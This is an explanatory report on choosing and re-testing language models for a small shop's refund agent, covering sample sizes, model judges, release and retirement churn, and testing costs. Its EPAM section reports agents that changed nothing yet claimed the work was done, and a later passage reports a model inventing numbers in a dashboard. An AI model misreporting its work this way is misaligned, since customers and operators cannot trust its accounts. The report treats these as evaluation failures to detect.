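Suppose the old refund agent passes 80% of cases and the new one passes 85%. The new agent alone passes 12.5% of cases and the old one alone passes 7.5%, so they disagree on 20%. With 50 cases, the five-point lead amounts to two or three refunds. Its standard error is 6.3 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±12 points, so the new agent could be anywhere from 7 points worse to 17 points better.

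The team can also work backward from the difference it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs:

n ≈ 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

| Cases on which the models disagree | Real difference in pass rate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | about 620 |
| 10% | 5 points | about 310 |
| 20% | 10 points | about 150 |
| 30% | 20 points | about 50 |

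A team needs far fewer cases if it tests both models on the same ones. If each model got its own random set, detecting the five-point difference in the example would take about 900 cases per model.

The table also shows why Anthropic can recommend 20 to 50 tasks for the early stages of building an agent, when one change often makes a large difference. Anthropic says more mature agents may need larger tests. Microsoft suggests five to ten tasks, which will reveal only very large differences. On ten tasks, the new model would have to win at least six and lose none for the result to be statistically significant.

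With so few cases, counting the disagreements is safer than using the formula. Eight wins against two losses is inconclusive, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

Larkfield gets 400 requests a day, so it could collect 620 cases in two days. Someone would still have to establish the right outcome for each, which would take about 52 hours at five minutes a case.

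If the new model is much cheaper, the team may not need to show that it's better, only that it isn't much worse. But a small test can't show that either, because the new model could get many more refunds wrong even if a test on 50 cases finds "no significant difference".

### Why repeated runs don't replace new cases

Running each case ten times costs only tokens, while adding cases costs staff time. Repeated runs average out the randomness in an agent's behavior, and Larkfield needs them to estimate pass^k, the measure of consistency. But they can't correct for an unlucky choice of cases. With r runs of each case:

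variance of d = (B + W/r) / n

B is how much the real gap between the models varies from case to case, and W is how much the results vary between runs of the same case. Running each case more times reduces only W's contribution, but adding cases reduces both contributions.

Suppose B and W each account for half the variance in the earlier example. With 50 cases run once each, the margin is ±12 points. Running each case ten times reduces it to ±9, and even unlimited runs would leave it at almost ±9. Running 500 different cases once each takes the same number of conversations as running 50 cases ten times, but it would reduce the margin to ±4.

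Repeating a test can make its results look more precise than they are. In the message-sorting experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each got the same accuracy in all five runs, but a different set of 40 messages could have given different results.

To choose a model for EPAM's chatbot, which answers questions about technical documents, researchers screened nine models and ran three finalists on five scenarios, three times each. All three passed every run, with average correctness scores of 0.995 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.989 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.977 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers chose Terra, while acknowledging that none of the differences was statistically significant. When they ran the chosen version on all ten of their scenarios, it failed five. The final round had 15 runs per model but only five scenarios, all too easy, and the finalists might have differed more on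 the scenarios it left out.

Reworded copies of a case have the same weakness. A language model can reword the complaint about the cracked table in fifty ways in a few minutes, but an agent that understands one version will probably understand nearly all of them.

### Checking a model judge against people

A program can confirm that $140 went to the right card, but it can't easily check whether the agent's explanation was clear. A model judge can grade thousands of explanations. Before relying on it, Larkfield should have two people in customer service label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's grades, settle their disagreements, and compare their final labels with those grades. If the two often disagree with each other, the criterion is too vague for a model judge as well.

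How often the judge agrees with people can be a badly misleading measure. If 90% of replies are good, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 90% of the time. The team should instead calculate what share of good replies the judge accepts and what share of bad ones it rejects. The average of the two is called balanced accuracy, and a judge that approves everything gets 50%. A random sample of 100 replies would contain only about ten bad ones, so the estimated share of bad replies the judge rejects could be off by 25 points. The team should look for more bad replies to include.

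A lenient judge makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose it accepts 95% of good replies but also 40% of bad ones. A model that gives good replies 90% of the time would score 89.5%, and one that gives good replies 80% of the time would score 84%. The ten-point difference shrinks to 5.5 points, and the team would need more than three times as many cases to detect it.

The judge's errors matter more if they favor some models over others. A judge that prefers long replies, for example, could rank the wordier model first even if its replies were worse. Judges also tend to favor writing from their own model family. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, GPT-5.6 Sol judged the chatbot contest that GPT-5.6 Terra won, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

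The paper also reports two checks on judges. In the database project, a judge changed 16.2% of its verdicts when it saw the same items twice, even with the temperature at 0. In an earlier study by the same group, three model judges looked for faults in 247 labeled software specifications. Their balanced accuracies were 81%, 87% and 89%, while a rule that considered only the length of the specification got 88%. The judges could still show a reader where to look, because they named the right type of fault in 84% to 92% of the faulty specifications.

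To make judges more reliable, Anthropic suggests writing explicit criteria, having a separate judge grade each one, and letting judges answer "Unknown" when they lack the information to decide. Descript, which makes video-editing software, uses judges with criteria from its product team and has people check them periodically. EPAM's researchers let a judge explain or prioritize failures but never decide whether an attempt passed. That seems right for refunds, where the database shows whether an attempt passed. Tone can't be checked that way, so Larkfield would have to use a judge or pay people to assess it.

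Passing these checks shows only that a judge works on replies like those in the sample. If a new candidate writes in a noticeably different style, the team should label some of its replies too. Judges also cost money. EPAM spent about $1.20 to have a small model convert 1,802 files of database code and about $3 to have another model judge the results.

### Choosing a model with fewer labels

Most of those 52 hours would go to cases on which the two models do equally well. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents Select-LLM, a method for reducing this wasted effort. Every candidate model first answers every question. The method then picks the question on which the most promising candidates disagree most, and a person supplies the correct answer. Select-LLM rates candidates whose answers resemble the correct one as more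 likely to be the best, then repeats the process.

The method starts by giving every model the same probability, P, of being the best. It picks the question with the smallest value of this sum over all pairs of models i and j:

sum of P(i) × P(j) × similarity of their answers

After a person answers, it updates each model's probability:

new P(i) ∝ old P(i) × e^(similarity of i's answer to the correct one / τ)

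The sign ∝ means that the method rescales the results to add up to 1, and τ controls how far one answer can shift the probabilities. Suppose two models each start at 50%, τ is 0.5, and their answers score 0.9 and 0.4 for similarity to the correct answer. The first model's probability then rises to 73%.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models. They used stored answers from public benchmarks, so they already knew which model was best and could repeat the search 1,000 times on random samples from each dataset. Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model every time, from 14.9% fewer on Russian-to-English translation to 81.8% fewer on one test of summaries. On six of the datasets, though, another method did better early in the search, so a team that could label only a handful of examples might not benefit.

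The method reduces labeling but not computing, because every candidate still has to answer every question. It also assumes a fixed list of candidates and reliable reference answers. The experiments didn't cover model judges or agents that hold conversations and change records, so the savings may not carry over to a refund agent.

Larkfield could use a simpler version of the idea. If both agents leave the shop's records in the same state, their refunds are either both right or both wrong, so the team can compare the agents without checking that case. If the agents disagreed on 20% of 620 cases, people would need to check only about 124, plus any on which both agents were wrong in different ways. This would show which agent makes better refunds but not whether either is good enough, since both might make the same mistake. To find that out, the team would still need to label every case in a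 random sample.

### EPAM's test system for three applications

*Beyond Leaderboards* turns much of this into an ongoing system. A team defines an application and what to measure, connects the application to the system, and plans and carries out the runs. It then checks the test for faults, compares only results from matching conditions, chooses a model, and publishes the results for monitoring. Anything the team hasn't measured stays blank instead of counting as zero, so missing results don't count for or against a model.

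The most relevant results for Larkfield come from an agent that handles invented support requests by searching documents, updating tickets and sending emails. Six models each attempted the same 49 tasks once. The researchers counted the runs in which the agent changed nothing, and how many of those ended with a claim that the work was done:

| Model | Runs with no change | Claimed success anyway |
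|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 got about equally little done, but GPT-5.5's replies usually acknowledged it. A shop would much rather have GPT-5.5, because a customer who knows that no refund has gone out can ask to speak to a person.

The table doesn't rank the quality of the models' work, because the researchers hadn't yet scored whether the changes were correct. Sonnet 4.6, which did the most, also created 13 pages that nobody asked for. Fifteen tasks required a contact address that none of the tools could supply. A rough automatic rule identified the false claims and may have counted too many.

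EPAM's rule for deciding whether a difference is real also has a flaw, which its own researchers found. The rule accepts a difference only if it is larger than the range of one model's repeated scores plus the range of the other's. This rarely gives a false alarm, but ranges tend to grow as a team adds runs, so the rule becomes less sensitive with more data. In the researchers' simulations, a difference had to be 5.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected with five runs per model, and 7.2 with ten. An ordinary statistical test needed 2.1 with five runs and 1.3 with ten. Larkfield would do better with the ordinary test or a count of disagreements.

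### What teams do in practice

Few teams have anything so elaborate. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, a different 19 from those in the study by Hardy and colleagues. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the participants worked in organizations ranging from tiny startups to very large companies. They described ten kinds of evaluation work:

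| Practice | People who described it |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with experts in the field | 15 |
| Turning broad goals into specific criteria | 14 |
| Choosing practical measures | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Informal "vibe checks" | 12 |
| Turning one-off checks into reusable tools | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
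| Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |

Only three of the 19 used model judges. Some consulted leaderboards to narrow their options, but nobody reported running a full benchmark suite on a product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

Four of the five difficulties they described concern getting a test to work at all. Thirteen people struggled to define what "good" meant, and thirteen struggled to choose a method. Ten had trouble agreeing on goals with colleagues. At one company, designers and engineers met to clear up the confusion and found that they had been talking about different things. Another ten ran into technical and practical obstacles, such as unreliable services and a shortage of people to label results.

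Similar problems had already appeared at Microsoft, which has far more money and expertise than most. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people there and emailed a survey to 12,878, of whom 332 replied. According to van der Maden and colleagues, the study found that manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort, that only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their products, and that 46.5% chose their measures ad hoc. These percentages need some caution because fewer than 3% of the people contacted replied, and only 182 of the replies concerned language models. The response rate was low partly because the researchers couldn't tell who worked on such products, so they deliberately emailed anyone who had contributed to a project containing code for them.

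### Turning results into fixes

The fifth difficulty in van der Maden and colleagues' study was knowing what to do with results. It was the most common, and 17 of the 19 participants described it. One team learned from a young Black woman that its chatbot sounded patronizing. The team believed her, but the cause could have been the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Another participant asked whether the company would withdraw a product that scored 0.5 for basing its answers on the customer's documents, but nobody would answer.

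This matters less for choosing a model than for improving a product. If Larkfield changes only the model and the new one does better, the team can adopt it without knowing why. But if neither model is good enough, the team has to work out why. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation along with the product, keeping a shared log of what the team learns, and changing one thing at a time. The log could simply list each change, its date, its effect and whether the team kept it.

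Changing one thing at a time can make a new model look worse than it is, because the model may do well only with a new prompt. Larkfield could try the new model with the old prompt first, then adjust the prompt and record the effect separately. It could also avoid the argument over the 0.5 by agreeing before the test on when to switch. For example, it might require that the new model never breaks the $200 rule and probably gets no more than 2% more refunds wrong. The team might then find that it needs a larger test, but it would know this before spending money on one.

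### The case for keeping informal checks

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are necessary because the software's answers vary and its tasks are ones where users can reasonably disagree about what is good. One participant called these checks "irreplaceable". Earlier studies had treated teams' reliance on their own judgment as a problem that better measures would solve.

Some of these checks were quite systematic. A designer working on a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, read the results aloud to hear whether they sounded like real people, and marked each one in a huge spreadsheet. Another participant wrote down what they liked and disliked about the model's output and turned the notes into criteria for a model judge, but still made the final decision themselves. Watching users can also correct developers' judgment. In one session,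 the engineers were sure they had seen a bug, but the user was delighted with the result.

The argument is convincing about how teams discover what to measure. It is weaker as a defense of choosing models by feel, because the researchers recorded what people said about their methods but didn't test whether their judgments were right. They also recruited partly through professional networks, which probably favored people interested in evaluation. Several of the products, such as the writing assistant, produce work that has no single correct version, unlike a $140 refund.

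Larkfield's staff might notice in an afternoon that a new agent apologizes four times before it looks up the order, which no one would have thought to test for. The team can then add this behavior to the judge's criteria and count how often each model does it.

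## How do frequent releases put evaluations out of date?

If Larkfield had finished a careful comparison of models on Monday, November 17, 2025, the comparison would have been missing a leading model by the next day. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24.

Scores did little to help developers choose among them. Willison's *43 posts tagged “evals”* lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already two months old. Willison later said that the "best" model, judged mostly by people's impressions, changed five times that month. His list shows only four changes, from Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5, but few teams could run four proper tests in a month.

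### A year of releases

The table lists some of the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over the following year, with the day of the month in parentheses.

| Month | Releases |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 (13), Gemini 3 Pro (18), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19), Claude Opus 4.5 (24) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (11) |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex (14) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (17), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19), GPT-5.3-Codex (24) |
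| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5) |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (16), GPT-5.5 (24) |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash (19), Claude Opus 4.8 (28) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (9), Claude Sonnet 5 (30) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 family (9), Gemini 3.6 Flash (21), Claude Opus 5 (24) |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (1), Gemini 3.8 Flash (2), GPT-6 Astra (3), Claude Opus 5.5 (22), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (28), GPT-6.1 Sol (29) |
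| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 (7), Gemini 4 Argon (13), GPT-6.1 Terra (26) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (9) |

Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* and show when a model reached the API, which can be later than its launch in OpenAI's own products. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date each current model might retire, which appears to be one year after launch. For example, Fable 5.1 launched on September 1, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, and might retire as early as September 1, 2027. The Google dates come partly from Google's release notes and partly from Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026) and Amplifying's *Coding Models Index*, which track other companies' releases.

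That is 32 releases in just under a year, or about one every 12 days, not counting xAI, Meta, DeepSeek or other makers. The investor Tunguz counts about 20 releases a month from the major labs and says a leading model keeps its lead for 41 days on average.

A test result can go out of date when the model's maker releases a new model, retires the tested one, puts a different model behind the same name, or changes the service around it. Makers publicize new models, but a team can easily miss a change made under an existing name.

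### Retirement

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 14 months after launch. It gave notice for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Willison tried for a weekend, one day before the first anniversary of that model's launch. Opus 4.5 retires on January 22, 2027.

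OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialized versions, but it may retire preview models with only about two weeks' notice. GPT-5 and o3 stop working on December 11, 2026, six months after OpenAI announced the date.

The recommended replacement for a retiring model can change during a long notice period. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, lists GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for GPT-5. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out ten weeks before GPT-5's shutdown. A team that acted promptly may have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommends, but waiting left less time to fix any problems.

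Other providers can retire a model before its maker does. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* set November 30, 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5, which was then four months old. Anthropic won't retire that model before July 2027. T-Systems retired Claude Fable 5 on the same day and suggested Fable 5.1 as its replacement, although Fable 5.2 had been out for three weeks. By contrast, DeepSeek kept serving its V4 Pro model after the retirement date it had announced, according to Amplifying.

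Retiring a model also removes the baseline for later comparisons. If Larkfield changes its test after the old model is retired, it can't find out how that model would have done on the new test. Before each shutdown, the team should run the old model again and save the full records, including the tool calls. The team may also need to replace its testing software, since OpenAI lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation tools.

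### A different model behind the same name

A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. An alias is a name that the maker can switch from one version to another. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` to a new version at least four times between May and October 2026. OpenAI's documentation recommends other models for use in products, so developers who read it shouldn't be surprised by the changes.

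On October 8, 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though the name "Gemini 3.7 Flash" sounds like a fixed version. Applications that requested the old model kept working, so their developers could easily have missed the change. Google announced more automatic routing on December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

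Redirecting a model name can also change what developers pay. Requests for DeepSeek V4 Flash now go to V4.1 Flash and are billed at the new model's prices. Amplifying lists the old model at about $0.10 per million output tokens in August 2026 and the new one at $1.20 during peak hours.

Fixed snapshots are not always available. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited the mental health advice of 41 models, only five of which offered a dated snapshot. The researchers accessed the rest through aliases or version names, and developers can update the models behind some of these names without notice. To track which model answered, the researchers saved the model name returned with each response. Larkfield could easily do the same, though this works only if the provider reports the name accurately.

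Using a dated snapshot doesn't protect a team from the model's retirement. The developer who started the forum thread asked whether an application could safely keep running if it switched from the dated version of GPT-5 mini to its alias. It could not, because OpenAI has scheduled both names to shut down on the same day.

Worries about changing models go back to at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their original test, its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. The March version had nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so the drop reflected a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. Much of the June version's code also failed the researchers' test because of extra formatting marks, even when the code itself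 worked.

The objection is right about what the study measured, but a change in a model's behavior can still break an application. If Larkfield's software was built for plain code, it might stop working when the model added formatting marks, however capable the model was.

### Changes around the same model

On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If Larkfield had spent those three days testing whether GPT-6 Sol could recognize a cracked table leg in a customer's photo, it might have rejected a suitable model. Providers' errors at launch can mislead a tester in the same way.

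Faults can also last for weeks. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes three in Claude Code, which Anthropic disclosed on April 23, 2026. They lasted from March 4 to April 7, from March 26 to April 10, and from April 16 to April 20, and together affected nearly all the product's users. At least one fault was present on 43 of the 48 days from March 4 to April 20, so almost any trial of Claude Code in that period would have been misleading. Anthropic published a similar account in September 2025, after three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers.

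Before the April disclosure, users had accused Anthropic of weakening Opus 4.6 to make Opus 4.7 look better. Anthropic denied it. Several engineers at SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article, had independently noticed changes in the model's performance. Their impressions were a good reason to investigate, but users couldn't tell from the output alone whether the model or the harness had caused the changes.

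### When a model suddenly becomes unavailable

A US export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026, including Claude Fable 5, which had come out three days earlier. Developers had been adopting Fable 5 quickly, and by its fourth day it was getting 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access resumed the next day.

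Fable 5 returned with new safeguards that sent some requests to Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter Smol AI. *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, from the newsletter AInauten, warns that this can affect ordinary debugging and reports a drop of about ten points on one coding benchmark since June. That figure is secondhand and may partly reflect chance. Still, a team that had tested Fable 5 in June couldn't assume it would get the same results in July, because some of its requests might now go to Opus 4.8.

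A shortage of computing power can also threaten access to a model. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions for this reason, but by July 18 it had decided to keep the model in its $100 and $200 monthly plans, according to Willison (2026).

Larkfield can't predict such interruptions, but it could keep a second model from another company ready, with a working prompt and a recent test result. The second model only needs to be good enough to use for a few weeks, so it doesn't have to win a close comparison.

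### Why switching takes more than changing a name

A new model may reject settings that the old one accepted. OpenAI warned developers moving to GPT-6 Astra that the model has no option to turn reasoning off, doesn't accept a custom temperature, and can call tools only through the newer Responses interface. A refund agent that still called tools through Chat Completions would need new code before anyone could test it with the new model. The latest version of Anthropic's API also returns an error if a request includes a temperature.

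Changes in default settings are easier to miss because they don't cause errors. GPT-5 used medium reasoning effort by default, while GPT-5.1 used no reasoning. A team that changed only the model name would have compared GPT-5 with reasoning to GPT-5.1 without it, and might have concluded that the new model was worse.

The same text can also cost more at the same price per token. Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6 and can produce up to 35% more, according to Kan and colleagues. A refund that used 30,000 tokens could use 40,500. The way text is divided changed similarly in Sonnet 5, which produces about 30% more tokens, according to Claude Marketplaces' *All issues*.

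Models also differ in how they approach tasks. Kan and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 reasoned more and made fewer tool calls than Opus 4.6. Suppose Larkfield's old model looked up every order three times, so the team added an instruction to avoid unnecessary lookups. Given that instruction, a new model that already makes fewer calls might not look up the order at all.

Testing a new model with old instructions can hide its strengths. Kan and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to build a dashboard, using an existing one as an example. Opus copied the example's home page, but GPT-5.5 left it out. The researchers were sure that GPT-5.5 would have included the page if asked. Its data was also much more accurate than that of Opus, which had invented many of its numbers. Judging the results by the home page would have favored the less accurate dashboard.

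Armin Ronacher, a programmer who builds agents, wrote in November 2025 that models differed too much for ready-made software to hide the differences. In the passages that Willison quotes, Ronacher says that models need different tool instructions, different handling of cached text, and different reminders during a task, so he preferred to write his own agent software on top of each company's tools. He also found testing the hardest part of building agents, because a separate testing system can't easily reproduce all the surrounding information an agent depends on. This is one developer's experience from a year ago, but it is consistent with EPAM's earlier experiment, in which rewording a prompt helped one model and apparently hurt another.

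Even a modest upgrade can make a model worse at some tasks. In August 2025, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as "a drop-in replacement" for Opus 4. Seven of the eight benchmark scores Willison listed rose, but the score on τ-bench's airline tasks fell from 59.6% to 56.0%. With only 50 tasks, a drop that small could be due to chance, but an airline would have had a reason to test the new model before switching.

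### When a test pays for itself

Suppose a new model might reduce what Larkfield spends on its refund agent. Testing the model properly, including adjusting the prompt, would cost $4,000. A successful switch would save $1,500 a month, and the team thinks the chance of success is 30%.

expected saving = chance that switching pays × monthly saving × months in use

If the new model stays in use for two months, the expected saving is 0.3 × $1,500 × 2 = $900, so the team loses $3,100 on average by running the test. If it stays in use for twelve months, the expected saving is $5,400, and the team gains $1,400 on average. The test breaks even at about nine months.

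Larkfield can keep using a model after a better one appears, so a model's useful life can be longer than the 41 days for which an average model leads. But the saving may end early if the old model gets cheaper or the new one gets more expensive. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after its release. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a promotional price that doubles on January 1, 2027, according to Amplifying.

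The example also leaves out the value of better work. If a new model handled five percentage points more of Larkfield's 400 daily requests correctly, and each failure cost $5 to repair, the team would save about $3,000 a month, twice the saving in the example. If the provider is about to retire the current model, Larkfield has to switch anyway, so a test is worth its cost if it helps the team avoid a bad replacement.

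Later tests should cost less than the first one because the cases, graders and agreed answers remain useful until the refund policy changes. If a repeat test cost $800, an expected saving of $900 would cover it even if the new model lasted just two months.

### Skipping releases or testing on a schedule

Larkfield could ignore most releases and test the best available model every six months. It would miss some savings between tests, but each test would be more likely to find a model worth adopting. If six months of releases raised that chance from 30% to 60%, the expected saving over the next six months would be $5,400, more than the test would cost. The team would still need to act sooner after a retirement notice or a serious fault.

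Many developers already seem to skip the leading models. The top ten high-performance models' share of use through OpenRouter fell from 55% in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, cited by 李 in *AI模型遭遇消费降级*. Tunguz reports that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models that aren't state of the art. The six models that handle most of those tokens have about 77% of the leading models' measured performance and cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5. Landymore (2026) reports in *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore* that spending on Anthropic's flagship was leveling off in August 2026.

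Token counts exaggerate the change, because developers use cheap models for work that needs huge amounts of text. In June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 29% of the tokens on Vercel's service but less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending.

Businesses also don't always spend the most on the most capable model. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of API spending and the more expensive Fable 5 for 8% among US businesses whose spending the financial company Ramp could see, according to Amplifying.

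Developers who pass over the leading model may still switch often. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that, in Vercel data from November 2026, models had a half-life of six weeks and most traffic went to models less than two months old. Cheap models can spread especially fast. DeepSeek's share of Vercel's tokens rose from less than 1% in April 2026 to 17% in May, after the launch of DeepSeek V4, according to a copy of Vercel's figures published by Host Hunters.

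These findings are compatible if developers often switch among models that are good enough and reasonably cheap. Vercel and OpenRouter make switching easy, so their customers probably switch more often than most developers. Neither company's data show how many customers tested a model before switching to it.

### Running a small regression set first

Larkfield can use a cheap check to decide which releases to test fully. Suppose the check costs $400, rejects 60% of the models that aren't worth adopting, and wrongly rejects 10% of those that are. If 30 out of 100 new models were worth adopting, 27 of them would pass, along with 28 of the other 70. The team would run 55 full tests instead of 100, and its average cost per release would fall from $4,000 to $2,600. The break-even time would fall from nine months to about six and a half.

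For the check, Larkfield could reuse its set of requests that the current agent handles well. If a new model would fail 5% of such requests, a set of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one failure. If it would fail only 1%, the chance is about 40%. Someone should read each failure before rejecting the new model, because an instruction written for the old one may have caused it.

Larkfield could also run this set on its current model every week. A sudden rise in failures might mean that the provider had redirected the name or introduced a fault like those in Claude Code, but the set wouldn't show which. It would probably also miss small changes.

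### Trying the model on live requests

OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests on both models before moving live traffic. After that, Larkfield could give the new model 5% of its refund requests, or 20 a day, and be ready to switch back. A fault that affected one request in ten would have an 88% chance of appearing on the first day. A fault that affected one in 200 would take an average of ten days to appear.

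A live trial is much slower at measuring improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 80% to 85%, the team would need about 430 requests on the new model, even with the rest of the traffic as a comparison. Collecting them would take three weeks, and someone would have to check the results for both models. Mistakes would also affect real customers, so Larkfield should have its payment software enforce the $200 limit whichever model is running.

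The team could avoid that risk by having the new model process copies of live requests without sending replies or issuing refunds. This works well for one-step tasks, such as sorting messages, but less well for conversations, because the customer is answering the old model's questions. If the new model asks for a photo and the old one didn't, there is no photo in the copied conversation.

### Routing tasks among models

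A team can also use several models at once. Some SemiAnalysis engineers use Claude to plan and start a new feature, then switch to Codex to solve hard problems or fix bugs, according to Kan and colleagues. Software such as Cloudflare's Auto Router can choose a model automatically, based on the task and cost. Routing is common among large users of Vercel's service, where high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average, according to the company's *AI Gateway production index*.

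Routing lets a team adopt a new model for one kind of task without moving everything else. It also makes losing a model easier to handle, provided the replacement already works with the team's prompts and tools. But providers can retire or change any model in use, so a team with five models has to follow five sets of notices and keep five sets of evaluation results current. If the team uses an automatic router, the router's owner can also change how it chooses models without the team noticing.

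Large companies may save enough to justify that work. Larkfield is small enough that it needs only one tested model for refunds, another for coding, and a backup for each.
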